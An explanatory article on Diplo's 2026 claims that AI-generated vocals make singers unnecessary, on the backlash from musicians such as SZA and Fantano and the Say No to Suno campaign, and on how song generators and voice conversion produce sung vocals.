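# Diplo's 2026 advice to musicians to adapt to AI or "become an Uber driver"

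## What Diplo said and where he said it

Diplo, the American DJ and record producer Thomas Wesley Pentz, made two statements about AI in music in the spring of 2026 that started arguments among musicians. On a podcast, he told the host, Daniel Wall, that AI now gives him the best voice he can get and that he no longer needs anybody to sing. In a post on X dated April 14, he told creative people to adapt or "give up and become an uber driver". News reports often treat the two statements as one, and few headlines mentioned the concession at the end of the post.

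He was talking about song generators, services such as Suno and Udio that turn a text description, lyrics or an uploaded recording into a finished song, including the singing. A generated vocal is a sung part produced by software rather than performed by a person. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, according to MusicRadar's *I can get the best voice from AI*. Fortune's *Grimes says AI can make music* (2026) reported in June that the company had announced a $400 million funding round at a valuation of $5.4 billion.

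### A producer of other people's voices

A producer in Diplo's position builds the track, picks or commissions the song and runs the recording, but someone else usually sings. His first Grammy nomination was for M.I.A.'s "Paper Planes". One of his first two wins was for "Where Are Ü Now", sung by Justin Bieber, according to *Diplo on shout outs from Kanye West and his chemistry with Skrillex* on the Recording Academy's site. MØ sings "Lean On", a hit for his dance group Major Lazer, and two of the three initials in the name of another of his groups, LSD, stand for the singers Labrinth and Sia.

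A March 4 release from his publicists, Sacks & Co., *Diplo Produces BTS' Highly Anticipated New Album ARIRANG* (2026), adds Beyoncé, Madonna, Robyn, Britney Spears and Usher to the list. It announces that he was executive producer of the Korean group's album, alongside their regular collaborator Pdogg, and produced five of its tracks himself. In it, Diplo talks of months in the studio and of letting the members "speak their stories as grown men". These comments read oddly beside an interview eighteen days later about not needing singers, but the release is publicity, and he had begun discussing the album in November 2024, well before the software improvements he would soon describe to Wall.

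Producers also work with singers who aren't famous. A session singer is paid by the job to perform on someone else's recording. Songwriters also often hire singers for demos, which are trial recordings used to sell a song to a publisher or an artist. Loren Allred, the guest immediately before Diplo on Wall's *Behind The Wall*, spent years doing both kinds of work after losing a record deal. One job was a demo of "Never Enough" for *The Greatest Showman*, then an unknown film musical. Her voice stayed in the film, and millions of people heard her without knowing who she was. Generated vocals probably threaten Justin Bieber very little, since his name is a good part of what a producer pays for. They can replace an anonymous demo singer much more directly, and a producer who stops hiring for demos also takes away work that occasionally gives a singer a start like Allred's.

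### What he told Daniel Wall

The Music Network dates the interview to April, when a clip of it was circulating on X, but Wall's own listing dates the episode to March 22, a little over three weeks before the X post. The episode runs for an hour and thirty-six minutes, and its description focuses on BTS, Blackpink and taking risks, with no mention of AI.

Diplo told Wall that he would not have made the claim "three months ago", and that the advances since then had changed his mind. Counting back from the episode's release, that was about the end of 2025, or somewhat earlier if Wall recorded the interview well before releasing it. Listening tests that used older software therefore tested vocals that Diplo did not rate as highly.

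In MusicRadar's transcription, Diplo said, "I can get the best voice from AI," and "I don't need anybody to sing the song anymore." He added that with some of the voices he had made, he "couldn't even get this take out of the best singer". Far Out's *Diplo says musicians are "not going to win" the fight against AI* gives the second quote as "I don't need to sing the song any more", which would make it a remark about his own singing. MusicRadar's version is more likely. MusicTech's *Adapt or give up and become an Uber driver* also prints "anybody", and Diplo seldom sings on his own records, so he would have little reason to say he had stopped.

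None of these three articles names a released track with such a voice on it, so for now the only evidence for the claim is Diplo's own judgment. He is an experienced listener, but he was comparing takes in his own studio and knew which ones were AI-generated. It is also somewhat unclear how he used the software. "Voices that I've made with AI" could include voice conversion, in which a program keeps the melody and timing of a recorded performance but changes whose voice it sounds like. Somebody still has to sing for that, even if it is only the producer humming. MusicRadar takes him to mean Suno or Udio, and his remark about not needing anybody to sing supports that reading.

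Diplo also argued that objecting to AI is futile, partly because of what customers want. He told Wall that nobody is going to choose "the artistry and the hard work". He allowed that some people will love those things, but said that 99% want "the best product made the quickest, made the cheapest", and that this is what the American economy is. He compared music to food, saying that people claim to want healthy food but buy what is cheap and quick.

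He gave no source for the 99%, which is best read as "nearly everybody". His argument rests more on the food comparison. Economists separate stated preferences (what people tell a pollster) from revealed preferences (what they actually pay for), and Diplo is betting on the second kind. Figures on what listeners play or refuse to play would therefore test his claim better than a survey in which they say they dislike AI music.

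He also argued from history. "It's proven every time that technology wins," he said, and pushback "always ages out pretty badly". His example was Splice. Patel describes it in *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on why push-button AI is "insulting" to musicians* as one of the biggest marketplaces for loops and samples. A loop is a short ready-made recording that a producer licenses and repeats in a track. Diplo recalled that people were angry at producers who relied on loops, and that hits like Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" came later. He described that song as more or less two Splice loops. Midnight Rebels' *Diplo Warns Producers To Adopt AI Or Leave The Music Industry* reports that he also drew a comparison with Lars Ulrich, the Metallica drummer who fought the file-sharing service Napster. Diplo concluded that anyone still complaining about AI is wasting a year, because "everybody else is going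 to just use it".

Midnight Rebels, a small dance-music blog, reports a part of the interview that MusicRadar, MusicTech and Far Out leave out. Diplo thinks experienced producers will get the most from these tools. His reasoning, which the blog mostly paraphrases, is that a song generator needs instructions, and someone who has spent decades digging through vinyl at shops like A1 Records, reading the sleeve notes and learning who played bass for Carole King, can describe a sound far more exactly than a beginner can. Younger producers often lack that vocabulary and get worse results. His demonstration was a batch of goth beats that he and a young collaborator generated in five minutes.

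This theory favors people like Diplo, who is 47 and has a large record collection, though that doesn't make it wrong. But it fits poorly with his argument about customers. If nearly everybody wants music quick and cheap, it is unclear how much they would pay for the extra precision that comes from knowing Carole King's bass player. Diplo would presumably reply that his formula also includes the word "best", and that once everyone can work fast and cheaply, taste is the only thing left to compete on. According to the same blog, he also thinks a human voice now matters less than a distinct brand identity. That would explain how he could spend months on a BTS album, which people buy because it is by BTS, and then call singers dispensable.

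### What he wrote on X

Diplo's April 14 post opens with the line that made the headlines, that creative people "need to adapt or just like give up and become an uber driver". He says that job will last only "until everyone has a waymo", a driverless taxi, so he expects machines to take it too. He admits it is "not cool or classy to speak like this", but says he is "not gonna candy coat the future" and "it is what it is". He then apologizes ("sorry for bad new's my purist") and closes by saying "there will always need a human mind and touch", because no AI will ever live with bipolar disorder or autism, as he and other creative people do. Netflix Junkie's *Adapt or give up* prints the whole post in its original spelling but wrongly says he spoke these words on the podcast.

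Many readers will have missed that last sentence. The headlines in MusicRadar, MusicTech and Far Out are about becoming an Uber driver or about a fight musicians cannot win, and the copy of the post embedded in MusicRadar's article cuts off at "there will always need". The full ending changes Diplo's position a good deal, since someone who thought software could make records by itself would not have written it.

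It is less clear which humans he means. MusicTech interprets the sentence to mean that AI still needs a person to guide it, and that people with unusual minds will guide it in unusual ways. On that reading, the songwriter or producer is still needed, and the post is consistent with what he told Wall about singers. Nothing in the post suggests that the "touch" he means is a singer's. He supports his claim by naming conditions that AI does not have, but he doesn't explain why a customer who wants the quickest and cheapest product would hear the difference.

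Reports disagree about the order of the post and the podcast clip. MusicRadar says Diplo shared the Uber line alongside the clip. Far Out says the clip went viral first, drawing praise from AI enthusiasts and anger from others, and that he posted afterwards. MusicTech also describes him as doubling down in the face of criticism. Both versions could be true if he reposted a clip that was already circulating and wrote his text above it. The order affects the tone of the post more than its meaning. The Uber line reads as a deliberate provocation if he published it with the clip, but looks more like temper if he wrote it after being insulted. MusicRadar calls the post viral too, but neither it nor Far Out gives audience figures.

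### His earlier dealings with AI

Diplo had discussed technology publicly well before the Wall interview. Input once asked him about a new album and his love of tech, and the headline on a 2023 interview with The Information referred to the "letdown" of Web3, the movement to rebuild the internet around blockchains. Web3 is only one minor case, but it is some evidence against the idea that technology always wins.

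The interview with The Information also describes Diplo's early use of generative AI. In February 2023, at the Greek Theatre in Los Angeles, he delivered a eulogy written with the help of ChatGPT to thousands of people mourning P-22, a mountain lion that had become a local celebrity. Diplo recalled a man telling him afterwards that it was one of the best speeches he had ever seen and that Diplo should think about running for office. "I couldn't have written it better than ChatGPT," Diplo said, admitting that he does not write many eulogies. His 2026 claim goes further because it is about AI in his own profession.

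Days after Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026, Diplo posted a hoax video that appeared to show him on the field inside one of the show's bush costumes. Viewers worked out that it was AI-generated, partly because the stadium in the clip had a roof and Levi's Stadium does not. AI Musicpreneur contrasted his $20 software subscription with the real dancers, who earned $18.70 an hour and rehearsed for eight days in costumes weighing 50 pounds. The site claimed that he created more buzz than they did, but it gave no measurement, and his video depended on a show that other people had built and performed.

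MusicTech reported in April that Diplo had invested in the AI company Aaru in March. *SZA Slams 'Disgusting' Artists Using AI* said it was unclear whether he also owns part of Suno. That article was prompted by the singer SZA's later attack on musicians who support the technology.

### Four claims

Taken together, the interview and the post make a case in four steps:

1. Generated vocals match or beat the best singers.
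2. About 99% of people want the best product made quickest and cheapest.
3. Resistance to music technology always fails.
4. Creative people must therefore adapt or leave.

The first claim can mean that a producer with a good ear prefers the generated vocals, or that ordinary listeners who do not know which vocals are generated like them at least as much as human ones. Diplo has direct evidence only for the producer's preference, but his argument about customers requires the listeners' preference. If listeners could hear that generated vocals were worse, people who want "the best product" would have to weigh quality against price, and the 99% might not all make the same choice.

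Taken literally, the third claim can be disproved by a single counterexample. A fairer test is what the people who resisted ended up with. Opponents of a technology can win payment, credit or limits on its use even if it spreads everywhere, and Diplo's talk of winning and losing leaves out that outcome.

The fourth step depends on the person Diplo is advising being able to adapt, which the other three steps don't show. A producer can adapt by learning to direct the software, and Diplo explains why someone like him would be good at it. A session singer who was paid to sing would have to find a different job in music, and Diplo doesn't suggest one in the post or in the reported parts of the interview.

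## How musicians and critics answered him

Most of the replies that reached the press came from famous musicians and critics rather than session singers. They are good evidence of the arguments people in music make about AI, but only a survey could show how many musicians hold each view. Stars also risk less by speaking up than session singers, who depend on producers for work.

Financial interests also make the statements harder to assess. In June 2026 Suno launched Spark, an incubator for independent musicians. Stereogum's *$5.4B AI Music Company Suno Announces Indie Incubator* (2026) reports that the fine print requires them to promote the company and never criticize it, so we could learn very little from a Spark musician's praise. Many opponents also have a financial interest, because they earn royalties from recordings that compete with AI-generated songs.

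### Fantano and the pleasure of making music

Anthony Fantano, the music critic behind the YouTube channel The Needle Drop, gave one of the bluntest replies in *This guy is a f\*\*\*\*\*\* idiot*. He read Diplo's post aloud and told him to shut up. He mainly argued that many artists enjoy the process of making things, and that this enjoyment is part of what makes art attractive as a career. He said that having AI do the work is "the complete removal of that journey". Some artists will refuse to use AI on that principle alone, and Fantano did not see why they should have to quit.

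Diplo could accept all of this and still be right about the market, since customers rarely pay extra because the worker enjoyed the work. Fantano's point is a stronger objection to his advice. Someone who became a singer because she likes singing gains little from a job describing voices to a computer, and might reasonably prefer to drive for Uber and sing at weekends.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, had already faced the same objection. A clip of him saying that people don't enjoy making music came to symbolize the company's divide with professional musicians, but WBUR (2026) reported in February that he doesn't really believe that. The rapper Tyler, the Creator shares Fantano's view. In 2025 he said he would not use AI on his voice to cover for things he isn't good at, because it is "OK to kind of suck", according to Complex's *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music*.

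Fantano also called the Uber line an insult to people who "work normal everyday jobs". Diplo does treat driving in his post as the job failed artists end up doing. Fantano suggested that Diplo give his studio and his money to a driver who would like to make music "with their hands and their brain".

Finally, he argued that Diplo says these things partly because he has invested in AI. The investment on record is in Aaru, which simulates groups of people to predict their behavior. Aaru would gain little if more producers used Suno, and a financial motive would not make Diplo's claims false.

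### Whether a song needs a life behind it

Other musicians object that AI has no experience to sing about. Damon Albarn of Blur and Gorillaz said in March that it "isn't possible for AI to make soulful music", as MusicTech noted in its coverage of Diplo's post. The rapper Ben Reilly argued this in more detail in The Fader's *Ben Reilly* (2026). Reilly was born in Brownsville, Brooklyn, grew up between New York and Atlanta in a single-parent household, and raps for people who share those experiences. He wrote that an artificial artist could have an origin story too, "if you program it", but he sees no true connection in that. He thinks the people who make AI music want to connect with an algorithm.

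Nick Cave had reached a similar view by January 2023, when a fan sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. In his newsletter, *The Red Hand Files*, Cave called the result "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He argued that songs come out of suffering and that data doesn't suffer.

Diplo ends his post with almost the same argument as Cave's, in the line about bipolar disorder and autism. They agree about what the software lacks, but Cave rejects the song, while Diplo wants somebody with a difficult life to direct the software.

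Neither explains how a listener would notice the difference. If suffering leaves something audible in a performance, people should be able to hear it without being told which recordings are AI-generated. But suffering may matter only when listeners know whose life the song draws on. Generated vocals could then pass unnoticed on an anonymous dance track but fail on a record that people buy because they care about the singer.

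Thomas Bangalter spent much of his career dressed as a robot in the electronic duo Daft Punk, but he told the BBC in 2023 that a robot was the last thing he would want to be in the world at that time. He said the duo had used machines to express feelings that a machine cannot have. Bangalter and Cave both spoke about three years before Diplo's interview, and Cave was judging written lyrics, so neither had heard the vocals that impressed Diplo.

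Skrillex, who made "Where Are Ü Now" with Diplo, said in his first formal interview in a decade that AI songs may go viral but cannot make listeners feel truly seen, according to Interspace Music's *Skrillex*. If AI songs can go viral, plenty of people will play them, which is almost enough to support Diplo's claim about customers. The disagreement matters more for musicians who depend on listeners' lasting attachment, for example to sell concert tickets.

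The producer Flying Lotus contradicts Diplo's prediction about singers. He expects AI to increase demand for human singers and instrumentalists, MusicTech reported, and advises them to "be better than the machine". His forecast can be tested against figures on paid work, unlike an argument about soul.

### The Say No to Suno letter

Objections about consent and pay were already well organized when Diplo spoke. On February 23, 2026, seven weeks before his post on X, artists' representatives published an open letter against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. The seven signatories include Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artist Coalition, Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt. Most hold positions in advocacy groups or music companies, so they know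 the business well but are not a random sample of musicians.

The full text, in The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno*, opens with the thieves who dressed as construction workers and robbed the Louvre in 2025. The signatories accuse Suno of a similar theft in broad daylight. They say it scraped artists' recordings without permission and built a product that now competes with those recordings.

They also accuse Suno of diluting royalties. Streaming services generally pool royalty money and divide it according to each track's share of plays, so every play of a generated song leaves slightly less for everyone else. The signatories cite 7 million Suno tracks a day, but that is the number people generate, and a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool.

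Streaming fraud gets around this limit because fraudsters collect royalties by playing tracks automatically, with no real listeners. The signatories cite the streaming service Deezer's finding that 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its platform are fraudulent. They add that Suno has not yet shown persuasively that it isn't contributing to such schemes. However, Deezer's figure covers tracks from several generators, and the signatories are asking Suno to prove a negative.

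The signatories answer the argument from history by saying that phonographs, cassettes, MP3s and streaming all reproduced or distributed music that people had made, while Suno takes that music to make substitutes for it. They leave out the drum machine and the synthesizer, which could also stand in for players. But their point about permission weakens Diplo's comparison with Splice, because a producer who uses a Splice loop has a license for it, while the signatories say Suno never asked permission.

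They do not oppose all AI. They call it "wonderful" that many musicians are embracing what they term responsible AI, meaning systems that respect and pay artists and prevent the mass distribution of junk. Diplo's reply that technology always wins therefore doesn't address much of their complaint. Even if everybody used Suno, it could still have to pay for its training data.

The campaign continued after his post. On June 3, a plane with a banner reading "Say No to Suno" circled over a conference in Santa Monica where investors were meeting, according to The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* (2026). Around the start of September, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without consent. Suno told Axios that the claims have no merit (*Suno launches new AI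 music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

### SZA's accusation and Diplo's denial

Suno's funding round started the dispute that drew Diplo back in. In early June, Shulman said that some of "the best artists, producers, songwriters" had invested in the round. Suno's representatives declined to identify the artists, according to *SZA Slams ‘Disgusting’ Artists Using AI*, which left people to guess who they were.

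In the middle of the month, Alex Reisner published *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* in The Atlantic. He had found four large datasets of songs circulating among AI developers, and The Atlantic released a free tool that let musicians search for their own names. Many producers did, and CDM's *Music in training sets is the new Spotify Wrapped* (2026) described musicians' discovery of their work in the datasets turning up "across every feed".

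According to Reisner, one dataset has 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. News reports that give a total of 12 million recordings count only the largest dataset, while those that give more than 21 million count all four. The number of different songs may be lower than 21 million, since Reisner found the New Radicals' "You Get What You Give" in two of the datasets.

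Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, defended the company in the same week. He wrote that Suno does not use artists' names as labels in its training data, and that its models should not reproduce the recordings they learned from, TheWrap reported. Reisner's examples, including a Suno track called "Thriller" that strongly resembles Michael Jackson's, suggest that they sometimes do. Brody's point about names also doesn't address the complaint about consent, because a company can still train on a singer's voice without using her name.

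On Saturday, June 20, the R&B singer SZA posted the results of her own search on Instagram. She wrote that AI had trained on 238 of her songs and that she was certain some were unreleased. She called musicians who support the technology "disgusting" and said nothing they could tell her would make it acceptable. Stereogum's *SZA Warns AI Is Exploiting Black Artists, Calls Out Diplo* (2026) quotes the posts at length.

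SZA was reacting to a post by her niece, a musician in her twenties who performs as VANS and taught herself to play guitar, produce, write and sing. SZA said the datasets included an unreleased song that VANS had teased online. The objection about consent is strongest in a case like this. Unlike a star, who can hire lawyers and has already been paid for her hits, a beginner may lose control of a song before she has earned anything from it.

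SZA then wrote that Diplo "has equity in suno" and was trying to have it learn from "the best and brightest black minds" in songwriting and production. She argued that Black people are 13% of the American population but influence the whole world's music, and that they have so little legal protection that they are the easiest to steal from. She added that she had not yet heard a "white AI song".

Taken literally, SZA's last remark is wrong, because AI companies don't copy only Black musicians. Reisner's article opens with an AI-generated song in the style of Bon Jovi, and the datasets include Nirvana, Pearl Jam and the Beatles. But her argument requires only that Black musicians contribute more than their share of the styles people ask for and get less than their share of the money. A count of AI songs by style would help test the claim about styles, but SZA didn't offer one.

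Diplo told Rolling Stone that he is "definitely not" an equity investor in Suno and that "the villain isn't the tech" (Wieduwilt, 2026, *SZA condemns AI music training after finding 238 of her tracks*). He also said that AI models had trained on more than 500 of his own songs. Stereogum looked for documents showing that he had invested in Suno and found none. SZA's posts give no evidence that he owns a stake, so there is currently no good reason to believe it, though Suno could settle the matter by naming its investors.

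Diplo's quoted denial covers only equity. It doesn't rule out that he helped Suno in some other way, such as by introducing it to writers and producers, but SZA gave no evidence of that either. His 500 songs are a weak defense. They put him in the same position as SZA, and he is free not to mind, but his consent doesn't extend to SZA's recordings.

The 238 SZA songs in the datasets do not prove that Suno trained on her music either. Reisner could connect only Google and Stability AI to any of the datasets, and only to one of the small ones. The German nonprofit LAION published the 12-million-track collection for academic research in November 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. Record companies had sued Suno over its training data five months earlier, so Suno must have trained its early models on something else.

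The better evidence against Suno is its own 2024 court filing, which Reisner also cites. In it, the company said it had trained on essentially all the reasonable-quality music files it could reach on the open internet. SZA's released songs were very probably among them. Her unreleased songs are less certain to have been included, but three of the four datasets are lists of links to YouTube or Spotify, so an uploaded leak or teaser could easily end up in one.

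### The supporters and Complex's list

The prominent French DJ David Guetta holds a similar view to Diplo's, telling Rolling Stone that "you cannot fight with this". He argues that a human musician knows only what he has learned, while AI can learn everything, including every chord progression in the history of soul and how often each one succeeded. He expects people to spend more of their time choosing the best of what AI produces. This resembles Diplo's theory that experienced producers will get the most from these tools, and both views favor well-known DJs.

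The rapper 50 Cent comes closest to Diplo's opinion of AI voices. He used AI to turn "21 Questions" and another of his songs into Motown-style records, and said the AI singers would have been competition for the real singers of that period. He also thinks the new versions will reach listeners who missed what he was saying the first time. "I don't like fighting fights that I can't win," he told Complex, according to Vice's *50 Cent Defends Use of AI to Reimagine His Classic Songs*.

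The producer Timbaland went further in 2025 and announced an AI artist called TaTa, whose music he would make with Suno. He said he was now producing "systems, stories, and stars from scratch", according to Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025). He has invested in AI companies, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat. Not all producers agree with him. Jack Antonoff, also a producer, called people who make music with AI "godless whores" in May.

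Complex collected the views of 26 artists in August 2026 and labeled 11 of them positive, eight negative and seven conflicted. Its editors chose the artists and included SZA in a list of rappers, so the proportions can't be generalized to hip-hop as a whole. Ice Cube's and Destroy Lonely's objections and Beanie Sigel's support also date from 2023, when AI software was much weaker.

Dr. Dre compares AI skeptics to people who opposed synthesizers. RZA used AI to prepare demos before recording with a live orchestra that could cost up to $60,000 a day, and finished in one day instead of ten or twelve, which presumably meant hiring the orchestra for far fewer days. Beanie Sigel, whose voice was damaged after a shooting in 2014, wanted AI to repair it. Tyga used AI for guitar solos and synthesizer sounds on his album *$tarface*, but insisted that "all the vocals are all me".

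In Complex's list, none of the eleven supporters says he no longer needs singers, and only 50 Cent praises AI's singing. They mostly defend AI for uses other than replacing vocalists, so their support for AI does not mean they all agree with Diplo's claim.

The conflicted group is just as mixed. Lil Wayne asked AI for verses in his style, decided that "they all suck", and says he loves the challenge. Cash Cobain accepts an AI voice but not a fully generated song, nearly the reverse of Tyga's rule. Ye, formerly Kanye West, made most of the early versions of his album *BULLY* with AI and called the technology the next version of sampling, then announced that the final release contained "NO AI". He evidently thought some customers would care, which fits poorly with Diplo's 99% figure.

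Musicians may also use the software more than they say in public. The rapper Fenix Flexin at first disputed that his 2026 hit "RUBBERZ" involved AI and showed his recording session as proof, but later admitted that he had used it. He maintains that AI had nothing to do with the recording process, though some listeners suspect it was used for the vocals.

Pusha T of the rap duo Clipse told fans in a question-and-answer session, reported by Complex, that he has used AI in music only to hear how guest parts might sound, "usually singing hooks/features". Nobody would hear the generated vocals on the finished record, but a producer might otherwise ask a demo singer to try out those parts before the guest arrives.

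## How software produces a sung vocal

Diplo could have got his "best voice" from a song generator, with nobody singing, or from voice conversion, which starts from a recorded performance. How these programs work matters mainly for his first claim, that generated vocals match or beat the best singers, because it shows what he was comparing with a singer's take. It also matters for his advice to adapt, because the software leaves part of a singer's job to a person.

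### From sound to tokens and back

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At 48,000 numbers a second, three minutes of music takes 8.64 million numbers for each stereo channel, far too many to predict one by one in a reasonable time. Song generators therefore work on a compressed version. *Live Music Models* (2025) defines a codec as an encoder that turns sound into a sequence of tokens and a decoder that turns the tokens back into sound with little audible loss.

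The encoder cuts the recording into short frames and describes each frame with several tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a fixed table. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) compares this to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections.

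The codec in *HeartMuLa* (2026), a set of open music models from January, uses 12.5 frames a second and eight tokens a frame. A three-minute song therefore takes:

180 seconds × 12.5 frames × 8 tokens = 18,000 tokens

Each token identifies one of 8,192 entries, which takes 13 bits, so the whole song fits into about 29 kilobytes. Other codecs use many more tokens. MusicGen, an influential open model from 2023, uses 200 a second, or 36,000 for the same song. The codec in *Live Music Models* uses 25 frames a second with up to 64 tokens each, or up to 288,000. A shorter sequence makes a full song easier to generate, but it usually preserves less detail, so the decoder has to fill in what is missing.

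For singing, the tokens also have to preserve the words. *HeartMuLa*'s encoder combines features from two speech models, which capture pronunciation, with features from a music model, which capture qualities such as timbre and phrasing. A note held for one second covers twelve or thirteen frames, so the pitch and the vowel can both change during it.

A language model then learns to continue these sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns to continue text. In training, developers give it the tokens of real songs along with their lyrics and descriptions, and adjust it so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If c stands for the lyrics, the style description and any reference recording, and u₁ to uₙ are the tokens, the probability of a whole song is:

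p(u₁, …, uₙ | c) = p(u₁ | c) × p(u₂ | u₁, c) × … × p(uₙ | u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, c)

Each factor is the probability of one token, given c and all the tokens before it. To generate a song, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it draws an end marker. Many systems predict several tokens at each step to save time. In *LeVo* (2025), the lyrics, the description and any audio prompt come first in the sequence, so everything in the song depends on them.

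The formula has no separate term for melody, phrasing or tone of voice, which all come from the same draws. A breath appears before the chorus because breaths were common at that point in the training recordings. Because the draws are random, the same lyric and description produce a different performance each time, which greatly affects how producers use these tools.

In *HeartMuLa*, the decoder is partly a second generative model. It starts from random noise and shifts it in ten steps toward detailed sound that fits the tokens, a technique called flow matching. *High-Fidelity Song Generation with Joint Discrete and Continuous Modeling* (2026) uses a similar division, in which a language model produces the tokens for the whole song and flow models then fill in the sound. Some of the texture of a generated voice therefore probably comes from this last stage.

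A known weakness of this division is that the second model usually learns from the clean tokens of real recordings but in use receives the language model's imperfect ones. Song generators also sometimes sing words that aren't in the lyric, and according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, developers have started training models specifically to avoid this.

### What Suno has disclosed

Suno and Udio launched their song generators without technical reports, so outsiders have to infer the design. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, gave a fairly detailed account in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital recorded after Suno released version 5.5 of its model.

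He said that Suno models raw sound, sampled 48,000 times a second, and that its models "don't know that there's vocals and instruments". He thought building in musical knowledge would have held them back, because a model built around the 12 tones of Western music would produce only those 12. The founders had calculated that generating good music would need far more computing power than they had, and their early breakthrough was to compress audio "really, really efficiently". When a user types a request for a 1990s hip-hop song about a road trip, language models write the lyrics and expand the genre into more detailed cues. The music model then turns both into sound.

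Shulman also said that Suno chose autoregression, the sequential prediction in the formula above, over diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole stretch of audio at once. He recalled that competitors' clips were much crisper but lasted only 10 or 12 seconds, and that Suno accepted poor sound to make complete songs. Google's Lyria 3 partly fits that pattern, since it is a diffusion model that makes 30-second clips with singing, according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*.

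The trade-off has weakened, though. DiffRhythm, an open system from 2025, makes songs of up to four minutes and 45 seconds with flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Modrzejewski and colleagues also cite a comparison of the two approaches, using the same data and architecture, in which neither was clearly better.

Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says the software compresses sound and predicts it in sequence. Judging by published systems, the compressed sound probably consists of tokens like *HeartMuLa*'s, but nobody outside the company knows how many a song takes. Suno has not said whether a second model fills in the detail. If Shulman's description is complete, the voice and the band come out as a single sound, and a producer who wants only the voice would have to extract it afterwards. *LeVo*, by contrast, predicts separate tokens for the vocal and the accompaniment.

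Shulman's remarks about tuning matter most for Diplo's first claim. He said that Suno's models are fairly small and that much of its advantage comes from data on which results its users prefer, which it feeds back into the models. Such tuning has become common, and 11 of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 in Modrzejewski and colleagues' survey report it. A producer who tries one of these systems hears a voice that developers have already adjusted toward what many people like, so it would not be very surprising if he liked it too.

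Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that the same tuning can make results less varied. A voice may then be very good without being recognizable. Shulman made a similar point while promoting a feature that puts users' own voices into songs. He argued that a song sung in a friend's voice will resonate much more than one in "some nondescript voice", even a very good one. The same goes for a famous singer's voice.

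### Voice conversion

*HQ-SVC* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of a typical voice conversion program. The program extracts what is being sung in a recording and the features that identify the singer's voice, models the pitch and volume, and then refines the output, using the target singer's voice in place of the original. It can imitate a singer whose voice was not in its training data.

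The method keeps the original melody and timing, so a dull performance stays dull even in a more attractive voice. It works best on a clean solo recording. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *YingMusic-SVC* that existing systems were unreliable on real songs, where backing harmonies interfere and the software misreads the pitch. Their own system did better under those conditions than the open alternatives they tested.

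The person on the original recording may not need much skill, as the DJ Josh Fawaz showed in July. Kennedy (2026), in *Josh Fawaz’s Suno Workflow Reignites Debate Over AI in Hitmaking*, describes a video in which Fawaz sings badly on purpose into a microphone and feeds the recording to Suno. Suno produces a smooth R&B vocal with a different tone, more refined phrasing and an American accent.

Suno seems to have used Fawaz's recording as a guide and generated a new performance, since strict voice conversion would have kept his phrasing. This gives a producer who can carry a tune but not sing it well an easy way to show the software which melody he wants. It would also make sense of Diplo's remark, because he could hum every part himself and still say, without much exaggeration, that he no longer needs a singer.

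### Suno's Voices feature

On March 26, 2026, Suno released Voices, which lets paying subscribers make songs in their own voices. The user records or uploads between 15 seconds and four minutes of audio and picks the best two minutes, according to Suno's *Voices*. If there is music in the background, the software isolates the vocal. The user then reads a short phrase aloud, and Suno compares it with the singing to check that both come from the same person. Finally, the user enters lyrics and a style and gets two songs.

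Nobody sings those songs, so the vocal is generated even though it sounds like a real person. Suno hasn't published how the sample guides the model. *HeartMuLa* and *LeVo* both accept a reference recording as part of c, and Voices probably does something similar.

The likeness to the user's voice is imperfect but adjustable. Suno's *Voices FAQ* advises users who don't sound like themselves to turn up the Audio Influence slider. In *Your Voice, Reimagined*, Phipps (2026) recommends recording for at least a minute and warns that a voice suited to an intimate folk song can sound flat in a high-energy pop track. Udio's Voices feature takes a voice from an earlier song and lets users blend two voices, which could produce a singer who doesn't exist.

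In *What's New in v5.5*, Suno suggests that singers use Voices to demo songs without setting up a microphone. A demo singer could produce more recordings that way. Only she can create new songs with her voice profile, so a producer who wanted her voice would still have to work with her. For an ordinary demo, though, he might often accept one of Suno's default singers instead.

### Making one chorus

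Suppose a producer has a beat, a tune for the chorus and four lines of lyrics. He hums the tune over the beat and uploads the recording. He pastes in the lyrics and adds a description, perhaps "intimate female vocal, close to the microphone, restrained at first, wide harmonies on the last line". Each request produces two songs, so ten requests give him twenty takes.

Many of the takes will have something wrong, such as a changed tune, a stray word or too much drama in the first line. He keeps the best one, separates the vocal from its backing and lays it over his own beat. Then he edits it as he would any recording, moving late words earlier and perhaps borrowing a line from another take. Suno sells its own program for this kind of work, Suno Studio, which Contrary Research describes as a generative audio workstation for subscribers on the Premier plan.

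A producer who works like this compares a singer with the best of twenty generated takes, and the average take may be much worse. Suppose only one generated take in twenty beats anything the singer would deliver. If the takes are independent, the chance that at least one of n takes beats her is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for twenty takes and 95% for sixty. Diplo said that "some" of his AI voices gave him a take he couldn't have got from the best singer. That could easily be true even if the software is usually worse than the best singer.

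Shulman describes his own product, Suno, in a similar way. He thinks it is very good at country and pop, possibly because they are more formulaic than other genres. He said that in its weaker genres it makes a lot of bad music, but "if you're willing to go for long enough, you'll find amazing stuff".

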